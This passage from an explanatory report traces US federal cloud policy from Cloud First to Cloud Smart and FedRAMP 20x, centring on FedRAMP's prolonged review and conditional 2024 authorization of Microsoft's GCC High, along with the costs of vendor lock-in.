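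Government-run systems had the same weakness without an outside assessor to make up for it. In the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), hackers targeted personal data, including Social Security numbers, on systems that federal law already required the agency to protect and test. FedRAMP did not cover those systems, and it exempted even a private cloud that a single agency ran for its own use in a federal building. An agency that avoided FedRAMP's queue by keeping its data on its own servers would have given up independent testing to a common standard, and the OPM breach shows how badly such a system could fail. One breach can't show whether such failures were more common than in the cloud, and GAO's two audits don't settle the question because they counted authorizations and documents rather than breaches.

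The government changed the programme's rules before it had settled these problems. A law of December 2022 wrote FedRAMP into statute and provided for a new board to replace the old one. In July 2024 *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024) cancelled the 2011 memo and, by FedRAMP's account, set out to expand the programme to many thousands of services. The backlog then shrank quickly. FedRAMP (2025) attributed this to putting nearly all its staff onto the queue and narrowing its final review. Reviewers would check that agencies had the information they needed to make a decision, instead of trying to remove every risk. In March 2025 the programme also began piloting automated evidence under a new process, FedRAMP 20x. The narrower review removed an obstacle, but it relied more on each agency's own reading of the evidence, which is where GAO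 had found the most gaps.

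## 2014 to 2019: why the US replaced Cloud First with Cloud Smart

In September 2014, nearly four years into Cloud First, GAO reported again on the seven agencies whose first migrations it had audited. They had 101 cloud services, up from 21 in 2012, and their reported cloud spending had grown from $307 million to $529 million. But the cloud's share of their IT budgets had risen only from 1% to 2%.

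The agencies had not considered a cloud service for about 67% of their IT investments, the systems and projects that they list in their budget requests. Most of these were old systems that still worked, and officials planned to consider the cloud when they replaced them. This broke OMB's rule, which covered systems of any age, though it made budgetary sense because moving a working system costs money. GAO asked Treasury, which held out longest, to set dates for assessing 189 of its 319 older investments. In July 2018, Treasury officials replied that they assessed a system only after deciding to replace, redevelop or retire it.

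By April 2019, when GAO published a larger audit of 16 agencies, the share of unassessed investments had fallen to 16%. But more than seven years after the 2011 strategy, only ten of the 16 agencies had guidance that covered both new and existing systems. The Departments of Education, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had no guidance for these assessments.

### What the agencies saved

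In the 2014 audit, agencies reported savings of about $96 million from 22 of their 101 cloud services. In the 2019 audit, 13 of the 16 agencies reported a combined $291 million in savings since the 2014 fiscal year, about $100 million of it from GSA. The agencies could give no savings figure for 411 (84%) of the 488 cloud investments that GAO examined, including all 115 at the Department of Defense.

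Some agencies had never tracked savings. OMB required quarterly reports on what its IT reforms saved, but its form had no category for the cloud, as it did for data centres and software licences. Other projects had no savings to report. Treasury had kept some old systems running alongside their replacements or had bought features that the old systems lacked. Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration had built new applications in the cloud, so they had no earlier costs to compare. HHS's reporting was inconsistent, as it claimed $55 million in savings from 17 investments but told GAO that it had not completed any migrations.

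These sums are savings, whereas the much larger $20 billion that Kundra identified in 2011 was his estimate of how much annual IT spending could move to the cloud. If an agency replaces a system that costs $10 million a year with a cloud service that costs $8 million, it has migrated $10 million of annual spending and saved $2 million a year. At that rate, moving the full $20 billion would have saved $4 billion a year.

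| Sum | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Existing IT spending that could move to the cloud | Each year, as estimated in 2011 |
| $1.38 billion | What 16 agencies spent on their larger cloud investments | 2017 fiscal year |
| $291 million | Costs that 13 agencies cut or avoided by using the cloud | 2014 to 2017 fiscal years combined |

Cloud spending of $1.38 billion is about 7% of $20 billion. The comparison is rough, because Kundra counted the cost of the old systems and GAO counted the cost of cloud services, many of which did not replace an older system. GAO also left out investments worth less than $1 million over their lifetime.

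GAO concluded that agencies had probably underreported both spending and savings, and OMB staff agreed that the public spending figures showed only a fraction of the total. *IT Infrastructure Modernization*, a policy paper from the Chief Information Officers Council, put projected cloud spending for fiscal year 2016 at more than $2 billion, while the 16 agencies in GAO's audit had reported $954 million. There was also some overreporting, because the Defense Department had misread NIST's definition of cloud computing and counted systems that did not qualify.

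Fifteen of the 16 agencies described benefits of the cloud other than saving money. The State Department replaced more than 800 paper forms with one application, which it estimated had saved 50,000 hours of staff time. The Labor Department rented extra capacity for its busy season instead of owning servers that sat unused the rest of the year, as Kundra had hoped agencies would. Veterans Affairs took about 30 days to build a website showing waiting times at its hospitals. GAO had asked the offices that bought these services for examples of success, so their accounts show that such benefits were possible but don't establish how common they were.

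### A security rule that worked against the cloud

An earlier OMB order also made cloud services harder to use. In November 2007, OMB launched the Trusted Internet Connections (TIC) initiative. Agencies had many separate internet connections, protected to different standards, and an attacker could get in through any of them. OMB told agencies to reduce the number and send all outside traffic through a few approved access points, where security equipment could inspect it. This suited agencies whose staff and servers were on their own networks.

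Suppose an employee in Denver opens a file that a cloud vendor stores in a data centre across town. If the agency's approved access point is in Washington, the request travels about 1,500 miles east for inspection and another 1,500 miles back, and the file returns the same way. When thousands of employees do this all day, every file they open passes through the access point, so the service can be slow no matter how much cloud capacity the agency rents.

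In September 2009, Kundra asked agencies to update their plans for complying with the Trusted Internet Connections (TIC) traffic rule (*Update on the Trusted Internet Connections Initiative*, 2009). Fifteen months later, he told them to default to the cloud. According to the CIO Council's paper, several agencies did not know whether their cloud vendors complied with TIC, or which policy should take precedence when the two conflicted.

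The August 2017 draft of the American Technology Council's *Report to the President on Federal IT Modernization* warned that agencies "often circumvent network-based security protections to use commercial cloud". The council, which President Trump had set up that May, gave no figures, so it is unclear how common this was. A rule meant to make traffic visible to inspectors had therefore encouraged some agencies to avoid inspection. Agencies also bypassed FedRAMP when it was too slow for them. The council found that concentrating on the edge of the network had also left weaknesses in applications and data.

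OMB could not simply drop the rule, because a 2015 law required agencies to apply Homeland Security's intrusion-detection tools to all traffic between their systems and the outside world, though it did not dictate the technology. Several agencies first piloted other ways of protecting their connections, and OMB (2018) published a draft revision based on the results in December 2018. OMB (2019) issued the final version on 12 September 2019, rescinding four memos, including Kundra's from 2009, and calling the old requirement "an obstacle to the adoption of cloud-based infrastructure". C4ISRNET's *New internet security policy will help agency cloud migration* (2019) described the change as long-awaited. The replacement lets agencies secure a wider range of network designs. *Trusted Internet Connections (TIC)*, from Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, calls it TIC 3.0.

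The conflict had lasted almost nine years, and the traffic rule stayed in force 11 weeks longer than Cloud First. Poor cloud adoption in those years is weak evidence that agencies were ignoring Cloud First, because some of them were obeying a different order from the same office.

### From the 2017 report to the final strategy

In May 2017 Trump ordered a report on modernizing federal IT. More than 100 companies and individuals commented on the August draft within three weeks (Liddell, 2017, *Final IT Modernization Report*). The American Technology Council, directed by Chris Liddell, delivered the final version on 13 December. GAO counted eight cloud recommendations in it. One was to update the 2011 strategy. Others required OMB to ask agencies which systems were ready to move but had not, and why, and then to work on the obstacles they named. OMB sent out those questions the same month.

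The result was Cloud Smart, which OMB published as a draft for comment on 24 September 2018 and as a final strategy on 24 June 2019. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported no major changes between the two. The final version came with 22 actions, 13 of which officials had already carried out since the draft.

Those actions were a different kind of order from the one in 2010, which required each agency to name three services and move them within 18 months. In 2019 nearly all the tasks fell to central bodies such as OMB, GSA and Homeland Security, which had to rewrite rules, publish guidance and improve contracts, some within six, 12 or 18 months. One of the few tasks for individual agencies was to choose two skill shortages and act on them by the end of the 2019 fiscal year. Cloud Smart set no quota of services to move and did not repeat the instruction to default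 to the cloud. OMB told agencies to look for the solutions, "cloud or otherwise", that best served their mission.

### Security, procurement and workforce

OMB organized the strategy around three subjects that it said earlier policies had treated separately. The first was security. OMB wanted agencies to protect the data itself, through encryption and strict control over who could log in, as well as the network around it. It also wanted contracts to require vendors to report breaches promptly and to give agencies continuous access to logs of who did what on the vendor's systems, which agencies need to investigate intrusions on their own.

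OMB also lowered expectations of FedRAMP, describing it as "a verification check" for agencies making their own decisions "rather than a panacea". A review of a vendor's controls cannot determine whether the service suits a particular set of records. OMB still wanted agencies to reuse one another's authorizations more often, and complained that their failure to do so duplicated a lot of work. Agencies can reuse authorizations and still make their own decisions if each has someone who can judge the shared evidence against the agency's own use. GAO's 2019 security audit found that agencies were weakest at this.

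On procurement, OMB asked agencies to buy more like a single customer, with common contracts and standard terms. In 2016, GAO had found that five agencies' cloud contracts left out some of the ten practices it considered essential for service-level agreements. But federal purchasing rules generally required standard clauses for commercial products to implement a law or match customary commercial practice, so the government could not easily impose terms that vendors did not already offer other buyers. OMB also warned that agencies were putting data in the cloud without setting out to buy cloud services, for example when a contractor stored government files on a rented system.

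The workforce section covered training, hiring and pay. Agencies were to compare their staff's skills with those needed for cloud systems, retrain people where possible and recruit for the rest. OMB wrote that agencies could outsource neither decision-making nor risk.

OMB described the new approach as a move from "buy before build" to "solve before buy". Under the older principle, an agency that needed software looked for an existing product before writing its own. Now it first works out what problem it has. An agency with four systems for processing grant applications might once have moved all four to the cloud and counted four migrations. If it starts with the problem, it may find that two of them duplicate a third and the other has hardly any users, then retire three and move one. It would report fewer migrations and probably save more money. OMB called this kind of review of existing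 software "application rationalization" and asked every agency to do it.

In the final Cloud Smart strategy, OMB told agencies not to build their plans around who owned the equipment or "what anticipated cost savings exist". The *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy [Draft for Public Comment]* had included the point about ownership but not the one about savings, which OMB added without explaining why. GAO's audit of missing savings data came out between the draft and the final version and may have influenced the change, but agencies had also been saying since 2014 that they often moved to the cloud for better service.

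### The official reasons and the ones others gave

Suzette Kent, the federal chief information officer, mainly justified replacing Cloud First by its age. She called it outdated in the White House's *OMB Announces Cloud Smart Proposal*, and told reporters in September 2018 that it came out "at a time when cloud computing was still new" (quoted in Nextgov's *White House tilts from 'cloud first' to 'cloud smart'*, 2018). She said the new strategy closed policy gaps to allow faster adoption and replaced a uniform approach with one based on each agency's needs. OMB's formal notice, *Request for Comments on 2018 Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* (2018), gave the purpose as "to increase cloud adoption across the Federal portfolio".

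In the 2018 draft, OMB wrote that Cloud First had "shortcomings" and that agencies had been slow to adapt because they had no "implementation plan or strategy". It removed both remarks from the final version. The second is hard to accept, since Kundra had published an implementation plan in 2010 and a strategy in 2011, with those words in their titles. OMB could more plausibly have said that nobody had enforced them.

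The CIO Council had argued that enforcement was weak in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. It credited Cloud First with giving technology chiefs the political backing to push for change. But it found that the budget guidance for the following year had not asked agencies to identify their three services, and that OMB had kept approving requests to expand systems outside the cloud without asking why. The council added that agencies had picked low-impact services to meet the target, which fits poorly with GAO's 2012 sample, where only five of 21 services were graded low-impact.

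GAO wanted agencies to carry out the existing policy by assessing every investment and recording what they saved, and did not call for a new one. Tony Scott, Kent's predecessor, told Nextgov that the new direction was sound and that security, procurement and workforce were often bigger barriers than technology. He wanted a stronger push away from custom software towards finished cloud products, and warned that without it the government would make its usual mistakes "only in the cloud this time". According to Federal News Network's commentary *Three Takeaways from Trump’s ‘Cloud Smart’ Strategy*, FedRAMP security reviews had become slow as agencies added authorizations of their own.

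### A failed order or an outdated one

Cloud Smart can be read as an admission that Cloud First had failed. OMB dropped the default and the quota, withdrew a rule that had obstructed the policy for years, and told agencies to understand their problems before buying anything. The CIO Council's criticisms support this reading. They came from officials who had served under the old policy, so a new president's wish to replace his predecessor's work cannot explain them.

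The evidence that Cloud First failed is mixed, though. The 16 agencies in GAO's 2019 audit reported that spending on their larger cloud investments rose from $296 million in fiscal 2015 to $1.38 billion in fiscal 2017, before Cloud Smart existed. Some of that growth came from better counting, since Defense had no figure for 2015, but reported spending still quadrupled with Defense excluded. On the government's public spending website, however, the cloud's share of IT spending at those agencies stayed flat at about 3%. These records are too poor to show how far short Cloud First fell.

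The stronger reading is that OMB kept the goal of more cloud use and changed the method. The 2017 draft report had advised agencies to consider halting purchases that extended old systems, and OMB's 2018 notice put more cloud use first among its aims. One of Cloud Smart's 22 actions was to speed up the approval of low-risk software. If officials had decided that agencies were moving too fast for safety, they would more likely have made agencies complete reviews before migrating. Instead they tried to remove what was slowing agencies down. Neither Kent nor OMB cited a breach of a cloud service or an unsafe migration as a reason when announcing the change.

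The replacement of Cloud First suggests that a quota and a deadline are weak tools when agencies lack skilled staff, good contracts and consistent rules. It is poor evidence that governments correct an adoption mandate once its risks become clear. In 2011 Kundra named skills and contracts among the conditions for a successful move to the cloud, but OMB took eight years to build a policy around them.

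### What Cloud Smart left unsolved

Route Fifty's *Cloud Smart strategy updates TIC policy* (2019) noted that the final strategy added little to the draft. Several of the hardest problems remained unsolved. GAO had recommended in April that OMB require agencies to report cloud savings at least quarterly, and OMB neither agreed nor disagreed. OMB promised a simpler authorization process but did not commit money or reviewers to FedRAMP in the strategy, and the review queue persisted into 2024.

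The work on staffing was also slow. In January 2026 the CIO Council's web page still listed five of the 22 actions as in progress. The page was probably out of date, because one of the five was the updated traffic rule, which OMB had issued in 2019. Three of the other four were about staffing: a survey of purchasing staff's skills, advice on guiding employees through a migration, and a plan for paying technical specialists enough to recruit them. OMB had planned to finish all three within 12 months.

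OMB addressed vendor lock-in in one sentence, which advised agencies to examine how much their work would depend on a new product. It separately told them to prepare for a vendor suddenly ending or interrupting a service. But it did not require agencies to plan for leaving a vendor or test whether their data could be moved, and it did not require any check on how many agencies relied on the same company. Its plan for bulk buying could increase that reliance, because common contracts make it easier for agencies to choose the same few suppliers.

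OMB also repeated that the head of an agency remains responsible for risk when a contractor runs the system. It did not explain how an agency could reject a service its staff already used every day if the evidence about the service's security turned out to be poor.

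## 2020 to 2025: a cloud service too widely used to refuse

FedRAMP faced this problem with Microsoft's GCC High suite, which includes e-mail, Teams messaging and many other products. The Justice Department began using it in early 2020. Almost five years later, FedRAMP's reviewers still could not tell how well it protected data. They authorized it anyway, largely because agencies already depended on it.

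Most of this account comes from one ProPublica investigation, published in March 2026. The reporters used internal FedRAMP memos, e-mails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymously. Three former officials spoke on the record about important parts of the story. Microsoft calls the reporting flawed, GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, and the Justice Department declined to comment.

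### The Justice Department goes first

Some Justice officials were nervous about moving court and law enforcement records to the cloud. The department allowed only US citizens to work on its IT systems unless it granted a waiver. Its specialists recommended GCC High because they believed it could meet their stricter security needs. Microsoft hired an assessor to test the service, and Justice did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, authorized GCC High and soon deployed it across the department.

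The programme office had not yet checked the service, but the Justice Department's decision put it on the FedRAMP Marketplace as "in process", where other buyers could see that a major department had approved it.

When the package reached FedRAMP in April 2020, the assessor and Justice had both applied the programme's requirements, so in theory there was little left to check. But GAO had recently found gaps in agencies' reviews, and a former reviewer told ProPublica that FedRAMP had begun to examine new packages more closely.

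### The missing diagrams

FedRAMP requires vendors to encrypt data as it travels between servers, so that anyone who intercepts it cannot read it. To check this, a reviewer needs more than the vendor's statement that the service uses encryption. In a typical e-mail service, one server receives a message, another has to decrypt it to scan for viruses, and a third stores it. A data flow diagram shows the servers, the connections between them and every point where the data becomes readable, so the reviewer can look for connections the vendor forgot to protect.

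The reviewers asked for such diagrams for every service in GCC High. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with its e-mail service, Exchange Online. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where it encrypted and decrypted the data. FedRAMP then supplied a template showing the detail it wanted. Microsoft repeatedly met with the reviewers and returned months later with material they considered incomplete. This went on for three years, and the reviewers never moved on from Exchange Online to the other services.

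John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the programme, blamed FedRAMP for the impasse. He told ProPublica that "there was always something missing because there was no standard" for the drawings. A company spokesperson said that the lack of a standard had caused confusion, but that Microsoft had found other ways to share the information and had provided comprehensive documentation throughout. The template weakens this defence. Reviewers also said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail.

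Microsoft may have been unable to draw the diagrams. It built its cloud services partly on decades-old software, and two people who worked on them for federal customers said its engineers had struggled to map the services. Microsoft replied that it runs one of the broadest platforms in the world and has to modernize it while serving millions of customers. It added that separating and hardening its systems is continuous work and has been a company-wide priority since 2023. An official deciding whether to accept the risk would have little reason to find an inability to draw the diagrams more reassuring than a refusal to share them.

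### Assessors who worked for Microsoft

Microsoft paid two accredited firms, first Coalfire and then Kratos, to assess GCC High. Because that arrangement can make assessors lenient, FedRAMP encouraged them to share privately any criticism they would not put in a report.

A former reviewer said Coalfire and Kratos privately warned FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. It said that it stood by its assessment and recommendation of GCC High, that its open discussions with FedRAMP were not a back channel, and that Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings and saw no need for any, because it had cooperated with the auditors.

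The evidence for what the assessors said in private is therefore one unnamed person's account. It is clearer that FedRAMP was unhappy with Kratos, because it put the firm on a corrective action plan, which can lead to a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors extra training.

GSA told ProPublica that the system creates no "inherent conflict of interest" as long as auditors behave professionally and honour their contracts. It said an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding so that the vendor can fix it. It did not answer questions about the back channel, in March or for ProPublica's follow-up article in April 2026. Private warnings are a poor substitute for formal findings because Justice and every later customer relied on the official assessment, in which Kratos recommended the service.

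### The 2023 intrusion and the end of the first review

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online mailboxes. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts that investigated major incidents.

When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of digitally signed data that proves who the user is. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could make their own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. A second flaw, in how Microsoft checked tokens, let the hackers use the key to open business and government mailboxes too.

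The hackers got into the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department. State discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log that Microsoft at the time offered only with a premium licence. By March 2024 Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that federal compliance rules did not consistently require sound handling of signing keys and tokens, so a vendor could pass a FedRAMP review and still have this weakness. ProPublica reported that the hackers entered GCC, a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorized. The intrusion gave the reviewers a good reason to insist on seeing how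 Microsoft's systems worked, though it doesn't prove that GCC High had the same flaw.

Chris DeRusha, the White House's chief information security officer, asked Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, for a briefing. Conrad told ProPublica that he left believing that he had to hold Microsoft to the same standard as other vendors, that the White House would back him, and that FedRAMP would take the political blame if hackers broke into a service it had authorized. DeRusha confirmed this account.

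In October 2023 Conrad told Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions, but still lacked the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorization. One reviewer told Justice officials that every time the team had managed to see inside one of Microsoft's "black boxes", it had found a problem.

### Microsoft and Justice object

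A fresh start would have suggested to customers, already worried by the long review, that something was wrong with GCC High. Bergin looked for allies in government. A Justice Department official told ProPublica that Bergin urged the department to use its influence on Microsoft's behalf.

The two sides met at GSA's headquarters that December. Rogers, by then Justice's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and across from Conrad. Bergin argued that Justice and an accredited assessor had already reviewed the service, so FedRAMP should accept their findings. He later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP doubted Kratos, it should have taken that up with Kratos, because FedRAMP decides who the auditors are. Two people at the meeting said that Rogers supported Bergin and criticized FedRAMP's work. Bergin did not dispute this account. According to Microsoft, which hired Rogers in 2025, she maintains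 that FedRAMP's approach was misguided and that FedRAMP improperly dismissed extensive evaluations by Justice staff.

Bergin's argument has some force, because a review system that relies on accredited firms makes little sense if the government repeats their work every time. But FedRAMP was asking for evidence it believed the assessor had never obtained, and a second sign-off on the same incomplete package would not have supplied it.

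Rogers also had a personal stake in the outcome. She had authorized the service and won praise for modernizing the department's technology. Without FedRAMP's approval, she would have been the official most exposed if someone hacked GCC High. Justice also could not easily leave the service, which it considered an improvement on the government's old data centres. The 2015 OPM breach makes that comparison plausible.

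### Authorization on 26 December 2024

In July 2024 OMB issued the memo that replaced FedRAMP's original 2011 rules. Young, OMB's director, wrote that FedRAMP must have the expertise to verify vendors' security claims. It should consistently check their "complex architectures and encryption schemes", using outside experts where necessary and sometimes teams that attack the service as a real intruder would. FedRAMP had failed to settle the question of encryption in GCC High.

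Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director that summer and restarted the review with a new team. To get past the argument about diagrams, the team examined whatever evidence Microsoft offered. It reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found "fundamental" issues with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. Eric Mill, then GSA's executive director for cloud strategy, recalled the team leader's verdict as "this thing sucks". An internal summary described "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

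Microsoft said FedRAMP never gave it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he was surprised and called them "pretty damning". He said he would normally associate such wording with a finding that a service was not worthy of approval.

According to the summary, refusal would affect "multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H", so the team judged it more worthwhile to authorize the service with conditions and keep overseeing Microsoft. FedRAMP granted the authorization on 26 December 2024, attaching a cover report that listed the deficiencies, warned that the package carried unknown risks, and advised agencies to study it carefully and take questions to Microsoft.

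Microsoft replied publicly in *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026) on the day ProPublica's article appeared. Lorimer, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that authorization followed "a comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP. He said the company had supplied extensive technical material, that repeated exchanges are normal for a large and changing service, and that plans to fix remaining weaknesses are a standard part of authorization. His post confirms that the review took several years and ended with problems still to fix, but it does not mention that FedRAMP ended the first review or that the second team lacked confidence in the system.

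### How use during the review made refusal harder

In April 2020 Justice was the only agency known to have authorized GCC High. A refusal then would have been awkward for one department and embarrassing for Microsoft. But agencies could deploy GCC High during the review, and other departments took Justice's authorization as a sign that the service met federal standards. Each new customer moved its mail and files, trained its staff and stopped maintaining its old system. By 2024 a refusal would have pushed all of them towards an expensive migration.

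FedRAMP still had the formal power to refuse. Agencies sign their own authorizations, so a refusal would not have shut the service down immediately. But agencies would have been using a service without FedRAMP authorization, against OMB's policy, until they switched to another service or Microsoft passed a new review.

Having more customers should not by itself have made approval the right decision. If, for example, leaving GCC High would cost each agency $10 million and a hidden flaw would cause each one $15 million in expected damage, refusal would save a net $5 million with one agency and $100 million with 20. If anything, more customers strengthen the case for refusal, because one flaw can expose all of them at once, as the stolen key did in 2023.

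The disruption of leaving a service influences a decision more than the expected damage from keeping it. The disruption is certain and immediate, and agencies will complain about it, while the damage is a guess about the future. FedRAMP's reviewers couldn't produce a rough figure for the damage because they had not seen enough of the system. "We can't even quantify the unknowns," one told Justice. Missing evidence is a reason to withhold approval before anyone uses a service, but once agencies depend on it, the reviewer has to show a specific danger that justifies disrupting them, and the missing evidence makes that harder. Microsoft's failure to produce the diagrams therefore hurt its case less in 2024 than it would have in 2020.

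FedRAMP could have acted sooner by setting a deadline for the first diagrams in 2020, taking the "in process" label off the Marketplace if Microsoft missed it, or barring new agencies while letting Justice continue. People who had worked on the review told ProPublica that FedRAMP instead let the process drag on. Barring new agencies would probably have been the most useful of these measures, because it would have kept a later refusal from disrupting more agencies, and no existing customer would have been cut off.

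OMB's 2024 memo partly sets that limit. FedRAMP may grant temporary authorizations for pilot projects, which end after 12 months unless the vendor is "in-progress for a full FedRAMP authorization". GCC High was in progress for nearly five years, so a similar service could move from a pilot into wide use in the same way.

### Who held the risk

At each stage, someone decided to use, recommend or approve GCC High, and could cite someone else's judgment for doing so.

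| Party | What it did | Whose judgment it could cite |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Authorized and deployed the service in 2020 | The assessor's |
| Assessors | Tested it, and Kratos recommended it | Microsoft's, through the documents it supplied |
| Other agencies | Adopted it during the review | Justice's |
| Defence contractors | Used it for military work | Microsoft's |
| FedRAMP | Authorized it for reuse in 2024 | Each agency's, since agencies must decide for themselves |

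Defence contractors had the weakest position. The Pentagon required their cloud products to meet FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing as a product that met them, though FedRAMP had not authorized it. Some contractors began to worry that they were breaking their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay. A post by Salmon, a Microsoft data security specialist, explained how to request documents offered as evidence under a nondisclosure agreement, but only customers could request them, so contractors had to buy the service before they could see the evidence.

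The rules do assign responsibility. Authorizing officials accept the risk for their own agencies, and under Young's memo the FedRAMP director decides how much risk is acceptable for a FedRAMP authorization. Lorimer placed "final risk acceptance" with agency officials. GSA went further in 2026, telling ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. That is hard to reconcile with the memo, which calls for FedRAMP to validate vendors' claims. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* still treats the memo as the basis of the programme.

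GSA's position is harder to defend because many agencies lack the staff to review the information thoroughly. The FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022 also pushes them to trust the package by making them presume that its security assessment is adequate. OMB's first draft of the memo said the presumption also meant that agencies needed no additional controls or tests. A GSA advisory committee called this "factually incorrect" in a 2023 draft letter, and Young left the claim out of the final version. An agency can now override the presumption if it has a demonstrable need for more security or finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient", but it has to document its reasons.

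The law directed agencies to presume that the assessment of GCC High was adequate, even though FedRAMP warned in its cover report that the assessment left risks unknown. An agency that took the warning seriously would have had to get the answers itself from a company that had not satisfied FedRAMP's reviewers in 480 hours. Smaller agencies could hardly have done so.

### Engineers in China

One of the unknown risks became public within months, when ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by "digital escorts" in the United States. Microsoft said the programme was tightly monitored and had additional layers of protection, and soon announced that it would stop using China-based engineers for the department. A week later ProPublica reported that the company had also used China-based support for civilian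 agencies on GCC. Microsoft said it was taking similar steps for those customers and would review whether it needed to do more.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and opened an investigation. He said that the programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk (Dudley, 2025, *Pentagon Warns Microsoft*). According to headlines in ProPublica's *Zero Trust Archives*, the Pentagon barred its technology vendors from using staff in China that September, and by the end of December President Trump had signed a defence bill with the same prohibition.

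Microsoft had used the arrangement for GCC High as well. The Justice Department bars non-citizens from maintaining its systems, yet an employee there told ProPublica that the department learned of the arrangement from the press. Microsoft acknowledged that the security plan it gave Justice did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Both accounts could be true if those officials had left or never passed the information on. Even then, another agency reading the security plan before reusing Justice's approval would not have learned about the foreign engineers from it.

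The reviewers missed a fact they could have found without access to Microsoft's code. They only had to ask who maintained the system and where those people worked, then check the answer. The 2022 law had a rule on foreign interests, but the rule applied to the firms that assess cloud services.

### Responses since March 2026

As of July 2026, ProPublica's list of the effects of its reporting included official action on the engineers in China but none on GCC High's authorization. FedRAMP could use a special expert review. After the 2023 intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended these reviews for authorized services in high-impact cases, and Young's memo provided for them, with a working group from across government and a fixed deadline.

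Microsoft says it has met the conditions of its 2024 authorization, but FedRAMP has few people to check that claim. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the programme's staff to about two dozen and its annual budget to $10 million, the lowest in a decade. People who have worked there told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that the programme has stronger governance and oversight than it had when GCC High arrived in 2020.

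The Justice Department can prosecute vendors that mislead the government about security, and in December 2025 it announced charges against a former Accenture employee over that company's cloud platform. She has pleaded not guilty, and Accenture was not charged. Justice was also GCC High's first customer, so any case about that service would mean investigating its own authorization. There is no public sign of one. Lisa Monaco, who as deputy attorney general launched the department's effort against such fraud, left in January 2025 and later joined Microsoft. Microsoft says that it followed all ethics rules in hiring Monaco and Rogers, that Rogers's hiring was unrelated to GCC High, and that Monaco does not work on federal contracts.

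FedRAMP 20x has changed the order of approval for new services. A vendor now gets its FedRAMP certification first, and agencies then make their own decisions, as officials explained at a July 2026 meeting recorded by GSA. If agencies wait for certification, a new service can't spread during its review as GCC High did. But services that FedRAMP certified in about 2020 or earlier still account for roughly 62% of the agency authorizations it counts as active.

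At that meeting, members of the advisory committee reported that agencies, vendors and assessors may not agree on what a certification establishes or what agencies must still do. They discussed whether Congress should clarify the presumption of adequacy but made no recommendation. Congress will have to take up the subject by 23 December 2027, when FedRAMP's authorizing law expires.

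## 2021 to 2026: how agencies became dependent on their cloud vendors

FedRAMP authorized GCC High partly because agencies would have found it hard to leave. Vendors also benefit from that difficulty when they set prices.

### When it pays to stay

An agency that leaves a cloud vendor has to transfer its data, rewrite software it had adapted to the old service, retrain staff, authorize the new service, and run both systems until the new one works. Suppose all this costs S, the current vendor charges P a year, a rival charges R, and the contract runs for T years. An agency that considers only money will stay while (P − R) × T is less than S, so the vendor can charge up to S ÷ T more than the rival each year without losing the customer. An official who plans only one budget year ahead in effect sets T to 1 and will accept a yearly premium almost as large as the whole cost of leaving.

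A free first year can make an agency dependent on a vendor. In an example with invented figures, an agency pays $2 million a year for security software, and another vendor offers a replacement that is free for a year and then costs $3 million a year. Once the agency has installed the replacement, going back would cost $4.5 million: $0.2 million to transfer data, $1.5 million to rewrite software, $0.8 million for retraining, $0.5 million for authorization and $1.5 million to run both systems for six months.

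| Choice over five years | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5 | Cost of leaving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old software | $2m | $8m | none | $10m |
| Take the free year and stay | $0 | $12m | none | $12m |
| Take the free year, then go back | $0 | $8m | $4.5m | $12.5m |

When the free year ends, staying costs an extra $4 million over the remaining four years and leaving costs $4.5 million, so the agency stays. It pays $2 million more in total than if it had refused the offer. The free year saves money only if leaving costs less than the $2 million the agency saves in the first year. The agency could have protected itself by agreeing on the later price before it installed anything. At $2.5 million a year or less, it would have paid no more in total than if it had refused.

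The example treats the two products as equally good. If the replacement stopped attacks that the old software missed, the extra $2 million might be well spent.

### Microsoft's 2021 offer

In the summer of 2021 President Biden asked the heads of large technology companies to help strengthen the government's cyber defences. Russian hackers had recently exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from federal agencies, in the attack known as SolarWinds. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. In November 2024 ProPublica published an investigation of what followed, based partly on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer. Most of them spoke anonymously.

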